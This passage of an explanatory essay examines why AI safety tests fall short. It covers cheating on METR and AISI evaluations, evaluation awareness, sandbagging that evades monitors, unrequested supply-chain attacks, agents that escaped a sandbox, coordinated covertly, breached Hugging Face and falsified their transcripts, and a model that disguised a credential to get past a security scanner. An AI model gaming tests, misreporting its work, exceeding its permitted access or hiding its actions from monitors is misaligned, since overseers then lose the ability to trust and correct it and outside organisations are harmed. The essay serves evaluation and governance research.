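Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, thinks the field should aim for much stronger claims. Its paper *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) gives the example of a guarantee that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use. This would take almost 30,000 test runs without a bad outcome.

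OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on that scale. The company took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use of AI and had Astra produce a new final response to each in a simulation. An automated monitor found no behaviour at its highest severity level, which covers harmful actions that are part of a broader plan. By the formula above, the true rate could still be about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

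Even that limit holds only if the monitor catches every case and the sample resembles the tasks Astra will later be given. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff use the model differently from the public. The simulation also replaced only the last part of each conversation, so it would probably miss a problem that builds up over a long conversation.

### Techniques the testers did not try

More runs reduce the role of luck, but they don't help if the testers are using the wrong method. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity. In a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. A developer that relied on the original test would have greatly underestimated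 the model's ability and been very confident in the result.

Small changes to a prompt can also affect results. Apollo Research cites a study in which subtle formatting differences changed some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It also describes how the top result on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, kept changing because people found better ways to prompt the models. Google's Gemini Ultra set a record with a new prompting technique, but OpenAI's GPT-4 did better than Gemini Ultra when both answered each question 32 times and gave their most common answer. Days later, Microsoft published another technique and took the record again.

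Testers can also stop too soon. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing changes both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security. If AISI had ended each run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of the model's 11 successes as failures.

Barnett and Thiergart say testers have no principled way to know when they have found a model's best performance. A model may also fail at a complex task because it lacks one part of the skill, then learn that part from material it reads while working. Testers also can't measure abilities they haven't thought of. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might identify a biological danger that no human expert had considered.

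How much this matters depends on how badly the model failed. A model that can't follow simple laboratory instructions, even after months of determined testing, is very unlikely to guide a novice through making a virus. Barnett and Thiergart's argument is much more persuasive when a model only just fails. Alder, the invented model, for example, scored below its threshold on virology questions until its testers gave it more time and a search tool.

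### Better tests or a different burden of proof

Apollo Research concluded that the tests needed to become more scientific. It compared them with aviation, which took decades to move from pilots' experiments to formal standards backed by statistics. A mature science of evaluations would establish exactly what a test measures, how fully it covers the situations a model might face, and whether another team would get the same result. It would also show how well results for current models predict the behaviour of later ones.

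Barnett and Thiergart are less hopeful. They think more thorough testing can improve estimates of misuse, but that some limits are fundamental as long as researchers judge models by their observed behaviour. In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), they proposed that regulators require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that development stop if the tests reveal an unacceptable danger or the developer can't justify its assumptions.

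Alder's developer would have to explain, for instance, why virology questions are a good measure of how much the model could help with a weapon, and why its testers' effort matches what an attacker could manage. These explanations would give a regulator something to examine besides a score. But the second condition could stop development even when nobody had found a danger. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that no developer can show it has drawn out a model's full abilities, a strict regulator could stop almost any advanced model. People who expect large benefits from AI would want evidence of danger before accepting such a halt.

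### Why models acting on their own are harder to test

To assess misuse, testers need to be better than the likely attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle. Testers can use versions that don't refuse requests, and can train a model to do harmful tasks. Most attackers can't do either unless they steal the weights. But a hostile government might have more skill and money than the testers, and an open-weight release gives attackers nearly the same access to the model that testers have.

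A model acting on its own doesn't need a person to draw out its abilities, and may be better at using them than testers are at finding them. It might also deliberately do badly on a test. Testers can sometimes overcome this by training the model on correct answers, which makes it more likely to show what it knows. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply examples of an attack that humans haven't discovered.

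Testing for early warning signs can also fail. A model may go from showing a warning sign to having the dangerous ability between two scheduled tests. The two could also appear together, perhaps because the same improvement in training caused both. Even experienced testers can misjudge how quickly models will improve. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

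### Tests of self-replication

AISI built a set of tests called RepliBench to detect early signs that a model could copy itself without human help. The tests cover separate parts of the process, including getting money and computing power, copying the weights and keeping the copy running. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

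This is a large increase, but a 60% success rate on the parts doesn't mean that a model would replicate itself 60% of the time. If the process had four steps and the model had an independent 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts. It would do much better if it could retry the steps it failed. If real replication also needed a step that the model couldn't do at all, it would never succeed.

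As of December 2025, AISI had seen these early abilities only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model it had tested had shown spontaneous harmful behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. This was reassuring about those models in those tests, but AISI's findings were different the following year.

### METR's time horizon

METR has a more general measure of how well models work independently, also based on how long a person would need for each task, like AISI's measure for hacking problems. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then calculates the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains. A horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that the model can work for ten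 hours without stopping, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

The measure is relevant to loss of control because a model that can manage only short tasks would probably struggle to escape its developer and keep itself running. The link is indirect, since doing so would take more than writing software.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same supporting software. METR defines cheating as exploiting errors in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. The test result depended on how METR scored these attempts.

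| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes treats finding a loophole as the same skill as doing the work, and gives a horizon far longer than METR's tests can measure. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how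 often models cheat, so another tester might get different figures even with the same scoring rule.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable when a measurement fails, but it makes the outside tester more dependent on the developer. It also assumes that the model fits the trend, which is one of the things a test is meant to check.

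AISI has the same difficulty. In July 2026, its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they often did not admit to cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time.

AISI reviews its transcripts by hand and believes that no successful cheating has inflated its published results. But it can't be certain it has caught every case, which again shows the limits of a negative result. Cheating also complicates Barnett and Thiergart's claim that tests give reliable lower bounds, because a success shows that a model has an ability only if the model solved the task as the testers intended.

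### Attacks that nobody requested

A capability score doesn't show what a model will do when it has a choice. In September 2026, AISI published a test of this on GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody appeared to have left internet access on by mistake. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra couldn't reach any real systems. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

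Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, although the attack was outside the exercise and nobody had asked for it. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had recognised that the reply was probably automatic.

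OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, gave a lower figure for AISI's test, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The two rates may reflect different sets of scenarios or different scoring. At either rate, the behaviour was common when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits. According to the system card, when AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra still attacked in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. At that rate, a tester who made 100 runs would have had about a two in three chance of seeing no attacks.

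Zero Energy showed that Astra could break into a well-protected network when told to. AISI's test showed that it would also sometimes attack other people's software when told only to solve an exercise. A developer can write clearer instructions, which helped a great deal, but the remaining 0.4% matters if people use the model millions of times.

In its own test, OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol some extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. AISI's test also examined whether models stay within limits during a difficult hacking exercise, but there Astra looked much worse behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautioned that its result didn't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

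AISI's result has an important weakness, because Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed nothing was real, the test would be much weaker evidence about how it would behave elsewhere. But a model can get this wrong. In earlier incidents, models from other developers acted against real systems after deciding that part of their environment was simulated.

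### Models that recognise a test

Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model's reasoning showed this awareness at a rate of 20.6%, up from 2%. In early 2026, Apollo found so much evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

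The rates have since risen. When Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, according to the system card, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%.

Astra behaved well in most of these tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its tests and the rates of awareness were high, so it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

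A model can recognise a test without cheating or sandbagging, just as a person can drive as usual during a driving test. But testers can't easily tell whether the model would have acted differently if it hadn't recognised the test. When a model reasons during a test about how people will grade or monitor it, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like one whose questions leaked into the training data.

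The true rates may be higher than measured, since a model doesn't have to write down everything that influences it. OpenAI measured how well models could follow instructions about the form or content of their own reasoning. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to underperform on purpose, could do so without its monitors detecting it, including monitors designed to catch sandbagging. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but it makes a low score from a model like Astra harder to trust.

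METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious signs, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR might worry more if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It says that ordinary tests before deployment can't settle this, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems. On that view, good or bad behaviour in a test is hard to interpret without knowing how the developer trained and monitored the model.

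### How testers can reduce the uncertainty

One response is to test models without their safeguards. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, and AISI regularly turns off filters for its cyber tests. This reduces refusals, a common cause of misleadingly low scores. Such tests answer much of the objection for misuse by people with modest resources, because these attackers will usually have a worse version of the model than the testers did. The tests do much less to address sandbagging or a technique that nobody has found yet.

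Longer and more realistic tasks also help, because they give a model more time to show what it can do and may make it less likely to detect that it is being tested. OpenAI checked the realism of its simulated coding tasks by showing another model a real record and a simulated one and asking it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the simulation was fairly convincing.

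Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had expressed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% reduction in the full set. This is decent evidence that awareness didn't produce the whole improvement, though the comparison can't account for awareness the models didn't write down.

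The most dangerous behaviour is also hard to test realistically. Testers can replay ordinary office work, but they can't safely give a model a real chance to attack a power station. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, despite initial precautions, and worked out who one of its human operators was. Several tests that did give models internet access have led to real break-outs.

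Examining a model's internal workings could answer the objection more directly, because Barnett and Thiergart's claim is about tests that rely on observed behaviour. If researchers could reliably identify a hidden ability or an intention to deceive from a model's internal activity, they would not have to trust what it did or wrote, but this is still a research goal. AISI tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an exercise published in December 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI described monitoring a model's internal activity as one of the alternatives it was investigating. Even a good detector would need a record of correct results before researchers could rely much on it when it found nothing, and they have few confirmed examples of models that spontaneously hide dangerous abilities.

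The remaining response is to leave a wide safety margin. Testers don't need to know a model's exact limit if its best plausible score is far below what the danger requires. METR used this kind of argument for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, with little danger that it would automate AI research or replicate itself outside human control.

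Suppose a model needed a horizon of 40 hours to survive on its own, a figure invented here because nobody knows the real one. The top of the range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is just under six hours, so the threshold is almost seven times as high. With a margin that large, the model could still fall short even if the tests missed a good deal of its ability. But if horizons double every 4.2 months, the rate AISI calculated from METR's data, later models would reach 40 hours in just under a year. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top of the range was already 40 hours by METR's usual scoring method, and far higher when METR discarded the cheating attempts.

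Wide margins are the most practical answer to the objection for models that are clearly weak at a dangerous task, because they allow for errors that testers can't identify individually. They don't help once a model is near the danger level, or when the measurement is too uncertain to show how near it is. The developer then has to rely on its safeguards and on evidence that the model won't use its abilities to cause harm. METR expects such evidence to become more important as models improve, but Apollo's three days with Astra show how difficult it is to get.

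## The objection that release is too late a point to test

By the time developers test a model for release, they have trained and stored it, and often let their own staff use it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that this is too late to prevent several kinds of harm. Testing before sale works for cars and children's toys because they mainly endanger their users, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

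Somebody could steal the model's weights, for example. That risk lasts as long as the developer keeps the weights, whereas the developer can end the risk from internal use by cutting off access. Employees could misuse the model, perhaps using a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. A model acting on its own could sabotage the company's research, copy its weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. METR thought a model might misbehave like this even during training.

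Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls the governance of advanced models inside AI companies a "critical blind spot". It predicts that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and warns especially about their use in AI research. A company that gives its best model to its researchers may build the next one sooner, and that one may speed up work on its successor. If the first model has a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to cheat, it could pass the flaw on to later models it helps build. The company could also gain a great deal of power without outsiders noticing.

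METR considered testing before release probably necessary, but it wanted companies to test earlier as well, at the latest before widespread internal use.

### How much AI research models already do

Developers now say their models do a substantial part of their research. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, and that by August Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

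These figures are the companies' own, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The amount of code is also a poor measure of research, because people can make most of the decisions even when a model writes most of the code. At OpenAI, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the system four to eight hours.

The results were less impressive in an outside check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Models therefore seem to speed up parts of AI research but not yet to replace researchers. Internal use still matters, because a model that writes most of a company's code has many opportunities to do damage.

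### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, an OpenAI model that the company never intended to release broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well this model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other or with the internet.

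*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

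The agents were trying to pass their test, and many had an impossible task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI says the agents were mainly looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In either case the attack was pointless. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had found their answers, but it didn't, and most already had an answer that would have passed.

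The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked. This is a problem for testing in general, because testers use these transcripts to find out whether a model cheated. Some agents, however, recognised that the others were hacking a real company and refused to join.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during training. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff investigated a security alert, linked it to ExploitGym and decided that the test could continue. By 4 July, the agents had overloaded a shared software service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed some of its flaws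 and resumed testing on 7 July. However, the leaders handling the problem had not understood that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

The attack confirms part of METR's argument, because a model harmed another company before release and a rule about testing before release would never have applied to the main model involved. But the attack happened during a test, so it doesn't show that an earlier test would have helped. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking task and turned off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times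 less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. If OpenAI had run the same test earlier in the same weak sandbox, the attack might have happened earlier too.

Better monitoring would have had a good chance of preventing it. OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. It later tried an upgraded system on a simulation of the incident. That system could have raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI had studied the attack closely by then, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

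### Other break-outs during tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. This is about one run in 23,500, but a large developer carries out enough tests for such rare events to happen repeatedly.

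Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, they were in fact online. The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a real company and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. It continued even after recognising that the company was real.
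- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems then ran. It considered whether it was on the real internet but talked itself out of the idea.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, though it acknowledged that three incidents can't establish a trend. It considers the break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were doing the exercise and did not deliberately escape. This seems right about the cause, at least for the two models that didn't know their targets were real. The distinction made little difference to the organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

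Agents in one of AISI's tests had also acted against real people that summer. In all three cases, people outside the organisation bore some of the risk of a safety test. A law that made developers test earlier and more often would create more chances for such accidents unless it also set standards for containment.

OpenAI strengthened its containment after July, but on 20 September another model, this one still in training, escaped and gained limited internet access. The Tribune reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, 12 days had passed between the agents' first internet access and OpenAI's discovery of the attack. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape.

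### The model that OpenAI's staff had to stop using

OpenAI also had problems when its staff began using a new model for their own work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

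In one case, staff asked the model to improve on a public benchmark and share its results only on the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions said to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them there. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other entrants had already seen the idea and used it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private answers and disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. Earlier models would usually have stopped at such a barrier.

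OpenAI's tests had not captured this behaviour. The company paused staff access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of a model's actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. It then restored limited access and said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

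This supports METR's claim that internal use can be risky, although the harm was small. But it is also a good argument against relying on earlier tests, because OpenAI's existing tests would have missed the problem whenever the company ran them. OpenAI learned what to test for by letting a few people use the model under supervision. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so companies should begin with limited use and be ready to stop.

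Neither this case nor the break-outs involved stolen weights or misuse by staff. The public evidence from 2026 therefore most strongly supports the concern about models acting on their own. METR's other two concerns remain plausible, but these incidents don't show how likely they are.

### Who requires a test before internal use

The companies' Seoul commitments call for assessment before and during training only "as appropriate". Some newer policies and laws are more specific about internal use, but few clearly require a test before internal use begins.

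OpenAI's safety framework, the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, has two main thresholds. If a model reaches the lower one, High, OpenAI must reduce the risks enough before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so this rule would cover a model that the company never meant to release. The rule requires tests only by implication, since OpenAI has to find out whether a model has reached the threshold.

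OpenAI acted on this threshold in August 2026, before releasing Astra. It said its preliminary tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it tightened its internal security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company would revise the framework to combine its safeguards for training and deployment.

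In November, OpenAI went further with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, "requiring a safety review to advance to the next stage". The company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage. This is close to what METR asked for in 2025, because a model has to pass a review before employees use it for practical work. But OpenAI itself decides whether the model passes, and says only that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decision.

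Google DeepMind's framework has covered some internal use since September 2025. If a model reaches one of the company's thresholds for AI research ability, the company reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use. This review gives less protection against models that are dangerous in other ways. Anthropic rebuilt its policy in February 2026 around published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

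Developers can use the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security calls for "lighter-touch model evaluations" at suitable points throughout a model's life. Developers can define these points by the amount of computing used in training, the stage of development or who has access, among other things. They must also carry out a full risk assessment before they put the model on the market. The code therefore requires some testing before release, but it lets developers decide whether to test at the start of internal use.

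California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires large developers to report. They must publish a framework that explains how they review risks when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". They must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months. The law doesn't prescribe a particular test or result, but it requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that promises in its framework to test before internal use must do so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

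Suppose the company behind Alder, the invented model from earlier sections, gives it to 50 engineers in March. Under a process like OpenAI's, the company would have to review Alder first. Under the EU code, it would need a light test only if it had chosen this stage as a testing point. In California, it might argue that use by 50 people is not extensive. Even if it were, the company would only have to follow its own framework and report any assessment it made.

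### Why release is still a useful deadline

Release is much easier to identify than the start of internal use. A model runs inside the company from the beginning of training. A few researchers may then try an early version, then one team, and eventually the whole staff, while the developer keeps producing new versions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were using software tools months before anyone would have called their model deployed. A developer could not run an eight-week laboratory trial on every version. If the rule instead took effect at a certain number of users, the developer could keep the number just below that limit.

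Testers also can't start until a model is running, so there is always some risk before the first result. METR suggested that, before training a model, developers forecast what it will be able to do, and avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. Such forecasts would help, but AISI's experts wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve their hardest cyber range. A company that relied on a similar forecast might train a model more dangerous than it was prepared for.

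Earlier checks are also expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. In August 2026, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy and delayed its largest planned run for longer. It said its security work had caused "great cost and delays". Careful companies would therefore benefit from a rule that also covered their rivals, as they would with testing before release.

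Companies have reasons for secrecy too. An outside tester with access to an unreleased model might leak information about it, and thieves could use a published report of its abilities to decide what to steal. METR accepted that secrecy gives some protection. It proposed that companies publish their rules for making decisions and disclose dangerous abilities responsibly, much as security researchers often wait before publishing a flaw. It also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers so that they could report a company that broke its own rules.

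These are good arguments against requiring a full set of tests before any employee tries a model. They are much less persuasive against a short review when a model is about to gain access to more systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report, explains that OpenAI's risks rise at internal deployment because staff can connect a model to the wider internet and to the company's chat, code and internal infrastructure. Because somebody has to grant that access, a rule that took effect at that point would be easier to enforce than one based on when "deployment" began.

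### Earlier checks and outside evaluators

Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers test their models at intervals during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, similarly argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a leading model. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.) The documents would cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misbehaviour. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

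A check at this stage is sensible because OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication by the agents both became more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. In at least one case, an agent stole the answer to its task and received a high score, which reinforced the behaviour. A developer tracking how often agents did these things could have stopped the run or changed the scoring before putting the model in a hacking test.

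Scheduled checks would still miss problems that arise between them, so OpenAI also monitors models continuously. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

In all these checks, the developer judges itself. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. These evaluators could see a model during training and internal use, while most outside testers get only a few days with it before launch.

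METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a small trial of this arrangement, and it had mixed results. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' private reasoning. OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. But OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate, which left out the earlier incidents in training, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text.

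The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that their wish not to discourage future cooperation affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Embedded evaluators would probably feel more of this pressure because they would work alongside the same people for months. They could be more independent if someone other than the developer chose and paid them and the developer could not decide what they investigated.

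METR now wants independent investigators to look for the causes of serious misbehaviour, The Decoder reports. They would try to find out which training had encouraged it and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests first publishing the basic facts from a shorter one.

Access alone would not have prevented the attack in July. OpenAI's own staff investigated the alert in June and let the test continue. An embedded evaluator might have judged the danger better, but could have stopped the test only if they had the authority to do so or OpenAI was obliged to act on their warning.

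## Whether tests of single models can detect a gradual loss of control

Embedded evaluators and checks during training can help a company notice when a model misbehaves. They are less useful against gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of control that could happen even if no model misbehaves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains the process in detail.

### Why institutions serve people

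People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have more influence because institutions need them to function, although this influence is easier to overlook.

A company needs workers to make its products and customers to buy them. Because the workers are also customers, the economy mostly produces things that people want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and for more than a century about 60% of output has gone to paying workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

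AI could remove this dependence one role at a time. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may beat a rival that waits for a person to check each decision, so the rival has to do the same or lose business. If AI does most of the work, most income will no longer go to workers. Workers will then have less to spend, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want. People may also see little point in training for jobs that AI is about to take, which would speed up the change.

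A gradual loss of control can happen without anyone planning it or any model disobeying. Institutions might also fail to correct one another. For example, the government could tax AI companies and share out the money, but people who live on government payments depend on the government more than it depends on them, and the companies could use their profits to lobby against the tax.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but have less and less say over what the economy and the government do. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities. The paper argues that this could end in human extinction.

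### A government that needs its citizens less

In a hypothetical country, the government collects $100 billion a year. People pay $80 billion of this through taxes on wages and spending, and companies pay the rest. Fifteen years later, AI does much of the country's work. The government collects $200 billion, of which people pay $40 billion and companies pay $160 billion.

The government is richer and people pay half as much tax, so voters may be pleased, but they have lost leverage. A tax strike that halved people's payments would have cost the government 40% of its revenue at the start, but only 10% fifteen years later. The government also loses less by letting schools decline, since educated workers no longer produce most of what it taxes.

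Over the same period, the government replaces most of its benefits officers, tax inspectors and police analysts with AI models, testing each one before buying it. The models make fewer mistakes than the officials did, treat applicants consistently and show no sign of deceiving anyone. They also follow lawful instructions reliably, which testers count in their favour. But an official who thought a policy was cruel could apply it leniently or refuse to apply it. Replacing such officials with obedient models removes this check and helps make the government less accountable, even though obedience makes each model safer on its own.

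Suppose a neighbouring country buys the same models but keeps officials who can overrule them and still raises most of its money from its people. Its citizens would keep more of their influence. The models get the same test results in both countries, so those results can't show which country is losing control.

Kulveit and colleagues find some evidence for the mechanism in "rentier states", whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments can act more independently of their citizens because they need less tax from them. The comparison doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable, however. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found oil.

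### Safety depends on where people use a model

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had already come to a similar doubt about tests while considering more ordinary dangers. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that most questions about safety make little sense until someone specifies the setting in which people will use the model.

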